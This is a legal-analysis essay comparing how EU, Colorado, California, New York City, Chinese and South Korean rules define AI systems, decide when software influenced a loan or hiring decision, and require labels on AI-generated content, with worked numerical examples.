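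The draft gives two examples of chatbots for officials who decide claims for health or care benefits. One answers factual questions about the claimant, such as her age, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about her particular claim and stays high-risk, because the answers influence the official's decision. Software that summarises medical reports is exempt as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That condition matters because a summary that omits a diagnosis can lead to a refusal, just as a recommendation to refuse can. Software that flags suspicious claims for investigation is high-risk even though a person investigates, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension.

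None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Credit scoring is a clear example, so a lender cannot use Article 6(3) for its scorecard, however carefully an officer checks the result. Its only other option is to argue that the scorecard is not an AI system, which is why the dispute over regression matters so much. The profiling override is drafted fairly well because it replaces a difficult question about influence with an easier one about what the software is for.

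Under the draft, a seller's labels have limited effect on how a system is classified. The Commission would judge a system split into harmless-looking modules as a whole. Tools for detecting financial fraud are outside the credit-scoring category only if fraud detection is their main purpose, and they then stay outside it even if their output later feeds into a credit assessment. A general chatbot counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, and one line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them.

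The Commission warns that a business can take on the provider's duties if it changes a tool's intended purpose. The lender might therefore have to meet obligations written for software companies if the Dublin officer pastes bank statements into the chatbot for a credit decision even though the maker has clearly excluded that use.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The official text, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Articles 3(1) or 6(3). The new paragraphs in Article 6 concern safety components of products. The main change for lenders is that the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026, will now begin on 2 December 2027.

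A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender whose scorecard predates the deadline may therefore never need to settle whether regression is AI, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Because "significant" is also vague, firms have a reason not to improve old software.

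Providers that exempt themselves under Article 6(3) must still register the system in an EU database. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the Commission had proposed dropping this duty and that the legislators kept a simplified version. Registration at least gives regulators a list of the exemptions providers have claimed.

The amendments also offer slight evidence about the definition. A new annex sorts AI systems into categories for the organisations that will test them, and one category covers expert systems and "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The annex is administrative and does not settle any particular case, but this category is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the Commission's exclusions.

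As of December 2026, Article 3(1) governs the act's bans on certain practices and the disclosure duties in Article 50, but not yet the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines on classification by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### Colorado's sixteen exclusions

The Colorado General Assembly instead defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) by its use in decisions about people, regardless of method, so nobody has to ask whether a scorecard "infers". But that definition would also cover a pocket calculator that a loan officer uses to add an applicant's salary and bonus, so the act needs exceptions.

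The definition has sixteen exclusions. Fourteen are for named technologies, such as calculators and spell-checking, and the other two depend on use. One excludes tools that only summarise, organise, draft, translate or route information. The other excludes technology that converses with consumers, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for an important decision and its usage policy forbids such use. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, points out that three of the sixteen presume that a person does the analysis, but the definition does not make clear whether a human role matters. California's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is clear on this, since it covers only technology that substantially or completely replaces human decision-making.

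Most of the list is easy to apply; a firewall, for example, is clearly exempt. The risk is that some names on the list can be read too broadly. A lender could argue that a web page that takes an applicant's income, debts and missed payments and returns "likely to be refused" is a calculator in one ordinary sense of the word. A judge who asked what the exclusion was for, as the English judges did with the chicken coop, would probably reject that argument.

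The more carefully drafted spreadsheet exclusion covers spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning, foundation models (large general-purpose models) or large language models. If the officer in Denver keeps her applicants in a spreadsheet and its maker adds a large language model, the exclusion would no longer cover it.

1. At first she uses only ordinary formulas that add up income and debts, and then reads the totals herself. The spreadsheet is excluded.
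2. The maker adds a language-model assistant, which she never opens. If "spreadsheet" means the product, the exclusion has gone overnight, for her and every other customer. If it means her file, nothing has changed.
3. She asks the assistant to shorten her notes on each applicant. The file now uses a language model and loses the exclusion, but she can probably rely on the one for summarising tools.
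4. She asks it to mark each applicant "safe" or "risky". No exclusion fits, and the spreadsheet is ADMT. Whether the lender owes anyone a notice then depends on whether the marks "materially influence" her decisions.

The act gives sensible answers at steps 1, 3 and 4. Step 2 is a drafting fault, and the legislature could repair it by removing the exclusion only when a model produced the output that someone relied on. There is a harder problem if she uses the spreadsheet's built-in regression function to predict defaults. The act does not define machine learning, so Colorado lawyers would have to argue about whether regression counts, much as European lawyers do. (The act excludes spreadsheets a second time, from its definition of a consequential decision, and there it requires "manual human analysis". A lawyer will eventually ask what "manual" adds.)

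### Counting operations

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a model as one component of an AI system, and a model needs other software before anyone can use it. To single out the largest models, Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so has extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold, so the figure mostly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

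California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the computation used for later modifications, and developers cannot rebut it. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

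With a numerical threshold for training compute, two engineers with the same training logs should reach roughly the same total, though they might disagree about whether to include abandoned runs. A developer also knows before training starts whether it will cross the threshold. If the figure goes out of date, the Commission can amend it without a new act of the legislature.

But the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to any particular harm. Fitting a regression scorecard to 100,000 past loans takes something like 10<sup>9</sup> operations, 10<sup>16</sup> times less than the EU's threshold, yet lenders can use the scorecard to refuse thousands of people a mortgage. The one-third guide has a similar weakness. If a model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a company that uses 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve the model's French becomes a provider. A company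 that uses a tiny fraction of that to remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests does not, though regulators would presumably worry more about the second modification.

### Three tools under each definition

The table assumes that each tool assesses individual people and that a person makes the final decision.

| Tool | AI system under Article 3(1)? | High-risk in the EU from December 2027? | ADMT in Colorado? | Compute thresholds |
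|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorecard based on regression | Disputed, and the Commission's guidelines lean towards no | Yes, if it is an AI system, because credit scoring is profiling | Yes, unless it sits in an excluded spreadsheet | Far below all of them |
| Rule-based checker for public benefits | No if it only runs fixed rules, yes if it is an expert system | Yes, if it is an AI system, because it evaluates eligibility | Yes | No training to count |
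| General chatbot that an officer asks whether to lend | Yes | Yes, though the maker and the lender may dispute who has the duties | Yes, because it recommends a result | Depends on the underlying model |

Colorado's definition gives more predictable answers than the AI Act's because the state legislature considered what people use software for before how it works. Suppose a programmer turns forty benefit rules into forty lines of code, and an error in one line makes the program wrongly refuse everyone that line affects. In Colorado, the program is automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Under the AI Act, it is probably ordinary software, unless the programmer stored the rules in an expert system. It would then be a high-risk AI system, even though the error would be the same.

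## American tests for when software has influenced a decision

The Denver lender's chatbot is automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under Colorado law, but a refused applicant has rights under that law only if the software also influenced the refusal. An office worker may glance at a dozen programs before making a decision, so legislators need a way to exclude those that made no real difference. New York City's test depends on how much weight the employer gave the software's output, California's on what the human decision-maker did, and Colorado's on whether the output affected the result.

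### New York City and the heaviest factor

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers only hiring and promotion. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias and must tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool. A tool qualifies if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

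Read naturally, "substantially assist" could cover a great many tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed it in its 2023 rules, under which the law applies only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's judgment.

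Suppose an employer scores candidates out of 100, with 35% of the weight on an interview, 35% on a work sample and 30% on the software, and the pass mark is 55. A candidate who gets 60 for both the interview and the work sample earns 42 points from them. If the software gives her 80, she passes with 66. If it gives her 20, she fails with 48. The software's score determines whether she passes, but it carries less weight than either of the other criteria, so the law probably doesn't cover the tool. She could argue that the software overruled the interviewers, but they never reached a separate conclusion for it to overrule.

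The rule about weight is also easy to get around. If the software counts for 40% of a candidate's score and two human criteria count for 30% each, the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and the work sample into one criterion called "human assessment", worth 60%, the law arguably stops applying, although every candidate gets the same score. Many recruiters use no formula. They look at a ranking, read some CVs and decide, so there are no weights to compare. The employer also makes the first judgment about whether the law covers its own tool.

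### California and what the person did

The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, finished its rules on ADMT in 2025. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out, they take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act, but with a very different threshold. California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and they define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person is involved only if she meets all three parts of a test:

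1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a decision, for example by supplying a key factor in it. The agency dropped that wording in 2025, so a business can now avoid the ADMT rules by having a competent person with authority over the decision review the file.

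A business can arrange all three parts of the test before it makes any decisions, and it can keep records of them. Nobody has to guess what the reviewer would have done without the software. But a reviewer can pass the test and still follow the software every time. The test is also vague about how much other information the reviewer must analyse. One bank statement may be enough for a small loan but not for a mortgage.

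This test would not apply to many lenders, because California's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by federal financial-privacy law. The loan example below ignores that exemption to keep the comparison simple.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which it defined as those that made an important decision about someone or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision, came from an AI system and was "capable of altering the outcome". Almost any recommendation is capable of that, even one that the decision-maker ignores, so a factor did not have to be large to count as substantial.

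The 2024 law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes two years and three legislative sessions of attempts to amend it before the replacement. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what the new act omits, including the duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to notify people, explain unfavourable decisions and reconsider them on request.

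The Colorado General Assembly replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence". Under the new test, the software's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

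On paper this is a change, because an output now has to affect the outcome, while under the 2024 law it only had to be capable of doing so. But the new wording is ambiguous. "Affects the outcome" suggests that the applicant would have got a different answer without the software. The words that follow suggest that the software only has to change the process, for instance by making a recommendation. On that reading, a recommendation influences an officer who relies on it even if she would have refused the application anyway. How many people the act protects depends heavily on which reading is right.

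### Two hundred recommended refusals

Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 200 applications, and the officer refuses 190 and approves ten. Without the software, she would have approved those ten and 40 more, so the software changed the result for 40 people. A test based on agreement between the recommendation and the decision covers all 190 refusals, while a test based on changed outcomes covers only 40.

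Nobody can identify the 40 afterwards. The officer decides each application once, with the recommendation on her screen, so nobody sees what she would have decided without it. All 190 files contain a recommendation to refuse and a refusal. Asking her doesn't help much, because if the software drew her attention to a missed payment, she may sincerely remember that the missed payment persuaded her and not know whether she would have noticed it on her own.

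The lender could estimate how many outcomes the software changes by taking 2,000 similar applications and hiding the recommendation from the loan officer on a random half. If she refuses 950 of the 1,000 where she sees it and 750 of the 1,000 where she doesn't, the recommendation turns about 20% of applications from approvals into refusals, assuming it never pushes her towards lending. A regulator would find this estimate useful, but the experiment cannot identify which applicants lost a loan because of the software.

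When nobody knows whether the software changed a result, the law has to decide who loses. American civil courts usually require the person making a claim to show that it is more likely than not to be true. Each refused applicant has a chance of 40 in 190, or about 21%, of being someone whose result the software changed. If the applicants have to prove that it did and have no other evidence, all 190 fail, including the 40 who are right. A rebuttable presumption moves the burden to the lender. The law then assumes influence in all 190 cases unless the lender produces evidence against it. If the lender has none, all 190 applicants get the act's protection, including the 150 who would have been refused anyway.

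Protecting 150 people unnecessarily is probably the cheaper mistake here. Federal law already requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice, and the same notice can satisfy Colorado's act if it includes the information the state requires. A new human review costs more, but only some applicants will ask for one.

The officer can also make the 40 visible by writing down a provisional decision before she sees the recommendation. If she first writes "lend" but later refuses, the software probably changed the result; if she refuses both times, it did not. These notes are the closest a lender can come to direct evidence, but they take extra time, which the lender may have bought the software to save, and an officer who knows that a recommendation is coming may write them carelessly.

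### Two meanings of "de minimis"

The act authorises the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office took informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed draft rules on 11 August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes two definitions of a de minimis factor and invites comments on which to adopt.

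| | Trivial-impact version ("Standard 1") | Substantial-factor version ("Standard 2") |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | It has only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact on the outcome | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | That alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a "significantly larger role" |
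| Evidence that helps the lender | The officer recorded her own judgment before the output was available, never viewed it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off | The officer reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with it, and she had the authority and knowledge to decide |

If the recommendation accounted for a fifth of the officer's reasoning and the bank statements for the rest, the refusal would fall under the trivial-impact version but probably not the substantial-factor version. However, nobody can measure reasoning in fractions, and "significantly larger" is about as vague as "materially".

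The trivial-impact version is closer to the ordinary meaning of de minimis. The other version brings back the 2024 law's phrase "substantial factor" but gives it a much stricter meaning. A court might doubt that a legislature that excluded de minimis factors meant to exclude every factor that is less than substantial. A defender of the stricter version could reply that the act already excludes "trivial" and "incidental" uses in a separate sentence, so "de minimis" would add little if it meant the same thing.

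Both versions included the same presumption. It applied when a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed the output before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. Using the output to screen what the decision-maker saw could substitute for reviewing it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that most CV-ranking software would fit this description, and that a recruiter who looked at a ranked list and hired from the top would trigger the presumption.

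For the 200 loan files, both versions therefore start with 190 presumed cases, but the lender rebuts the presumption differently under each. Under the trivial-impact version, its best evidence is a judgment that the officer recorded in advance, which separates the 150 files from the 40 where the software changed the decision. Under the substantial-factor version, the lender can show that she read the bank statements, understood them and had the authority to lend. If she did that in all 190 files, the lender could rebut the presumption in every one, including those 40. A careful officer can still follow a recommendation in a close case, and her careful reading would then count as evidence that the recommendation had not mattered.

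### Agreement and causation

On 6 October the department published an interim draft that adopted the substantial-factor version. Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice but objected to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He wrote that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, and so "penalizes accuracy".

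Crenshaw is right that agreement between an officer and the software does not show that the software influenced the decision. If both judge every application correctly, they will always agree, and the presumption will cover every refusal even though the software changed none of them. In the example above, the presumption is wrong about 150 of 190 refusals if influence means a changed outcome. But a presumption decides who has to bring evidence, and the lender has the files. Crenshaw also worries that the presumption removes the incentive for human review. That seems mistaken, since a documented review rebuts the presumption under the version he supports.

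His objection that agreement with the software is weak evidence of its influence also applies to the part of the draft that helps business. Under the August wording of the substantial-factor version, the lender's evidence may include that the outcome was consistent with the bank statements. In a close case, the statements may be consistent with both lending and refusing, so their fit with the officer's decision does not show that they caused it and is only weak evidence that the software didn't influence it.

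Crenshaw has a better argument from the statute, which requires both a factor that is not de minimis and an effect on the outcome. Under the August wording, a lender rebuts the presumption by showing that the output was de minimis. If an officer relied heavily on the recommendation but would certainly have refused anyway, the lender has no obvious way to rebut the presumption, although on one reading of the act the software did not affect the result. The interim draft partly addresses this problem by accepting hard cut-offs that the lender applies consistently. A lender that refuses everyone whose debts exceed a fixed limit can show that it would have refused an applicant over the limit with or without the software.

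The Chamber proposed dropping agreement from the trigger and making the officer's authority, knowledge and independent review the legal test. That would bring Colorado close to California, which industry groups had already pointed to as the model. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected in its July comments that a "non-de minimis factor" is a far lower threshold than California's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, from September, describes Colorado's definitions as broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU's data protection law. These objections are accurate, but they are mainly complaints about the statute. California's agency considered a broader test and rejected it, while Colorado's legislators chose one.

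Consumer groups feared that the rules would let too many companies avoid responsibility. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre, and two other groups welcomed the department's decision to write rules. But at the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to evade responsibility. The 40 changed refusals show how this could happen without any dishonesty by the lender.

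### The rules Colorado adopted in November

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. They presume that software influenced a decision if an output about a person, such as a score or recommendation, "is reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on hiring). The output no longer has to agree with the decision for the presumption to apply, but a decision that went against the software is among the evidence an employer can use to rebut it.

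If so, the department removed the feature that Crenshaw objected to and made the presumption broader. In the loan example, it now covers all 200 files, because the officer saw every recommendation. The ten people this adds got their loans, so they have nothing to appeal. The change matters more to an applicant whom the officer refused after the software recommended approval. She would have had no presumption in her favor under the October draft. Now the lender has to show that the officer departed from the recommendation, which it can usually do with a copy of the file.

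The adopted rules also give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because he saw the score, but he can probably rebut it if he has evidence of his own review. He cannot rebut it if he simply hires the top name on a ranked list. The examples should help people classify typical cases consistently, which the phrase "materially influence" alone does not. Staney also reports that the evidence now includes whether the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. Time is easier to measure than independence, and 190 refusals in one afternoon would be hard to reconcile with an independent review of each.

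Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Businesses have complained about the short notice throughout. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups raised it at the October hearing, along with possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which he noted does not bind the attorney general later.

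### The same files under each law

To compare the laws, suppose the officer read the bank statements in 130 of the 190 files she refused and looked only at the recommendation in the other 60. Of the 40 refusals that the software changed, 25 are among those 60, and 15 are among the 130, where the recommendation decided a close case. Assume also that she understands the software and may overrule it.

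| Test | Refusals covered (of 190) | Changed refusals covered (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed outcomes, if anyone could observe them | 40 | 40 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | 190 | 40 |
| Colorado, trivial-impact version, with a provisional decision noted in every file | 40 | 40 |
| Colorado, substantial-factor version, with no records of her review | 190 | 40 |
| Colorado, substantial-factor version, with full records of her review | 60 | 25 |
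| California | 60 | 25 |

When a lender keeps good records, Colorado's rules produce the same result as California's. The evidence that rebuts Colorado's presumption is nearly the same as California's three-part test, and the main difference is who has the burden of proof. If the lender can document only 90 of the 130 careful reviews, Colorado's presumption still covers 100 refusals. In California, a regulator who alleges that the officer was not involved would normally have to prove it, and missing records alone do not put a decision under the rules. Lenders in Colorado therefore have a much stronger reason to keep records, but neither state's rules cover the 15 applicants whose files the officer read before the recommendation swayed her.

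New York City's law does not apply to loans. If the 200 files were job applications, the 60 rejections based on the recommendation alone would bring the tool under the law, and the employer would need an audit. The other 130 would count only if the recruiter gave the recommendation more weight than anything else she read, and she probably could not say whether she did. Unlike Colorado's rules, New York City's law requires a check of the tool as a whole, so it matters little which candidates the software affected. An audit could show that the tool scores one group lower than another, but not why a particular candidate was rejected.

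### A second look by a person

Once the act covers a refusal, the applicant can ask the Colorado lender for meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The lender need not reveal source code or other trade secrets. Crenshaw's description of the statutory standard is incomplete because it mentions only training and the authority to override.

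The lender owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, turned it into a factor test. A lender would weigh the kind of review needed, how bad and how reversible the harm is, how useful the primary evidence would be, its own size, the extra cost and the supply of qualified reviewers. No single factor would be decisive, and the lender would have to prove its case with specific evidence.

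The department added a presumption that review is commercially reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, unless review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. In one example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease after its software counts rental violations that an investigation had cleared. The company has to look at the tenant's evidence.

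In another example, closer to the refused loan, a shop's software rejects a customer's application for a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. The reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence. This kind of review takes little work and is easy to prove, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires a reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output. It also does very little for a customer who thinks the threshold is a bad guide to whether she will pay.

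The draft also bars ADMT from assisting in the review. This is clearer than a duty not to "default" to a machine, and Staney reports that the ban survived into the adopted rules. It still needs some interpretation. The same draft allows a review to include correcting faulty software and running the decision again, so the ban cannot cover all software. Presumably the reviewer may rerun the lender's corrected scorecard but may not consult another one. She may also use a chatbot to summarise the bank statements, because a tool that solely summarises is not ADMT. If the summary omits the applicant's second income, she could confirm a mistaken refusal without breaking the rule.

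The ban would also be hard to enforce. For every review, the draft requires the lender to record who the reviewer was, her training and authority, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, her access to information about the software, her decision and a written justification, but it does not require a list of the software she used.

### x.AI's lawsuit

x.AI sued in April 2026, while the 2024 law was still on the books, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement has been suspended since. The company's objections include vagueness. The U.S. Justice Department challenged the law on a separate ground, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

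The repeal weakened the equal-protection objection more than the vagueness objection. The 2024 law's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted software that a company used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which made it an obvious target for an equal-protection claim. The 2026 act has no such definition and leaves discrimination to existing state law, so there is much less basis for that claim. The vagueness objection can still be made, because "materially influence" is no more exact than "substantial factor". But the attorney general's rules now include examples and a list of accepted evidence, which should make it harder for a company to argue that it cannot tell what the act requires.

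According to Staney, the court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and it was still in place as of 3 December. The act still applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must normally first give a company sixty days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed. A lender that refuses loans in January without sending the required explanations therefore faces little immediate risk, but it would be unwise to assume that the pause removes its duty to send them.

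## Disclosure laws and the line between AI-generated and AI-assisted

Colorado's lending rules depend on how a program's output affected a decision, while disclosure laws depend on what a machine did to a text, picture or recording. Drafters of disclosure laws therefore have to separate fabrication from ordinary editing. Many phones automatically brighten and sharpen every photograph, so if a law required a label on every picture altered by software, almost all pictures would have one and people would stop noticing the labels.

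### What the EU makes software companies mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output. This duty does not apply where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not "substantially alter" the input or its meaning.

The European Commission explains these phrases mostly through examples. Software can lighten a photograph, blur a face, delete a background or fill in a few pixels at the edge without marking the result. It must mark the result if it lightens a photograph so much that the message changes, replaces a face, or makes a composite picture that changes how people or events appear.

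Examples settle typical cases well, but an agency can change them. The draft guidelines of May 2026 required marks on AI translations and on colourised black-and-white pictures, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026). The final version, ten weeks later, exempts both, although the statutory words are the same. Colourising is a borderline case because the software adds new content, such as the colour of a dead soldier's scarf, yet most viewers would say that the picture still shows the same man. The Commission has now given regulators an answer, though a court could still reach a different one.

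The bigger difficulty is that the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, which the provider is badly placed to make. The provider's software adds the mark during editing, before anyone knows what the picture is for. An object-removal tool removes a litter bin and a protester in the same way, but only removing the protester is likely to change the picture's meaning. The easiest solution is to mark every picture the tool edits, but then a reader who checks a suspicious photograph learns that AI altered it without learning whether the alteration mattered.

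The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out how providers who sign it should mark AI output. Most files get two layers: a digitally signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark inside the content. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The code requires one on passages longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process, so roughly 150 English words) and exempts "very short text" because a watermark needs room to work. The threshold doesn't depend on how much a person contributed, so a 100-word press statement written entirely by a chatbot can probably go out without a mark.

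### Labels that people can see

Article 50(4) requires deployers to add visible labels in two situations. The first is when the content is a deepfake, which the act defines as a picture, recording or video that AI made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The test is how the likely audience, including any children or elderly people in it, would take the content, regardless of the deployer's intentions.

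The European Commission reads "existing" to include people and things that could plausibly exist. The definition therefore covers an invented eyewitness but not an elephant driving a car. This serves the law's purpose, since an invented witness can deceive people as well as a cloned politician can. But it strains the word "existing", and a court might reject it.

The need for a label can also depend on context. An advertisement may show a real car against AI-generated scenery without a label, provided it does not mislead anyone about the car. It should still carry the provider's hidden mark, because the software generated the scenery. Removing a passer-by may also be too minor to need a label. But substantially editing the background of a news photograph with AI may well make it a deepfake. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need a disclosure too, though the deployer can put it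 somewhere unobtrusive, such as the opening credits.

The second situation is text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest", unless a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, and the publisher must make public the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility.

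This exemption does not depend on how much of the text a machine wrote. A newspaper can publish an unlabeled article written entirely by a chatbot if an editor has properly checked it. An article written entirely by a journalist needs a label if an AI tool substantially reworks it after the editor's approval. Readers therefore learn little about who wrote the words, but they do learn whether anyone has taken responsibility for them, which is arguably more useful in a news report.

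The code makes inadequate review hard to prove. Signatories without their own editorial procedures must adopt a policy naming the responsible person and the reviewing staff, but they need not document individual reviews. If a website's only editor approved 200 machine-written articles in an eight-hour day, she would have 2.4 minutes for each, too little to check many facts, but a regulator would struggle to show this without a log of who reviewed what. News organisations already subject to media standards can rely on their existing procedures.

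The guidelines are also inconsistent about translation. They exempt AI translations from the hidden mark, but they say that a machine translation reviewed by a person needs no visible label because of that review. This implies that an unreviewed translation of a news article does need a visible label, even though its provider had no duty to mark it.

### "Generated" and "modified"

The first draft of the code, from December 2025, sorted content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final code, published on 10 June 2026, does not make deployers choose between the two. For pictures, video and text, the only compulsory element is the acronym "AI". The code encourages signatories to add "generated" or "modified", and an annex offers an icon for each word and a plain one. The Commission's user tests found that the icons with words were clearer than the plain version, which is all the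 code requires.

There is a good reason to keep the distinction optional. If it were compulsory, every deployer would have to decide when a heavily edited picture stops being modified and becomes generated, and a wrong answer would be a breach. The code leaves this second line vague but attaches no penalty to it. Sound is a partial exception. An audio-only deepfake must begin with a spoken disclaimer, and signatories must say whether AI generated or manipulated the recording "where appropriate". Publishers of text may also label only the machine-generated passages, which is a form of severance.

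The code is voluntary. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Commission found it adequate on 8 July and that the European AI Board endorsed the finding the next day. Regulators will mostly check whether signatories keep their commitments, while companies that have not signed should expect more questions and compare their own measures with the code's. The code is not quite a safe harbour, because under its own terms following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

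All of Article 50 now applies. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label content and providers of new systems have had to mark output. Providers of older systems had until 2 December, and Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Works published before 2 August don't need labels, but a text generated in July and published in September is covered.

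### China's three degrees of certainty

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and build on the country's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", its term for machine-made media. Under the older rules, services that generate or "significantly alter" content must add a visible label if the result could confuse the public. The new measures also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, and they tell platforms what to do with a file that a user uploads:

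1. If the metadata shows that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
2. If the metadata shows nothing but the user declares that AI made it, the platform says that it may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

The grades measure the strength of the evidence. They handle missing information better than a yes-or-no label does, and they spare a platform from accusing a user because of an unreliable detector's result. But they don't clarify the line between AI-generated and AI-assisted work. If an app lightly retouches a real portrait and records this in the file as AI generation, the portrait gets the firmest label. If a forger fabricates a whole scene, strips out the metadata and declares nothing, the image gets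 the weakest label, or none if the detector misses it. A viewer could easily mistake the grades for a measure of how artificial each picture is, and so misjudge both.

### California, South Korea and India

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment scheduled it to take effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text. The company must put a hidden disclosure in content that its system "created", and must give users the option of a visible one on content that the system "created or altered". The Act draws its lines by using a numeric threshold to decide who has duties and by excluding a whole medium.

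The two phrases leave a gap. If someone uploads a holiday photograph and has the system remove a stranger, the system has altered the picture, but it is doubtful whether it created it. The hidden disclosure must give the time of the content's "creation or alteration", which suggests that legislators expected edited pictures to carry the disclosure. From 2027 large platforms must tell users when a file's provenance data show that AI "generated or substantially altered" the content, and "substantially" is another vague adverb.

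South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A business that offers generative AI must indicate that the output is AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video "difficult to distinguish from reality" (in translation), the business must do so in a way users can clearly recognise. That standard depends on the audience's perception. A painterly portrait that passes for a photograph on a phone but is obviously a painting on a large screen would be a borderline case. The duty falls on the business that supplies the AI service, so a newspaper that merely uses one to illustrate an article has no such duty.

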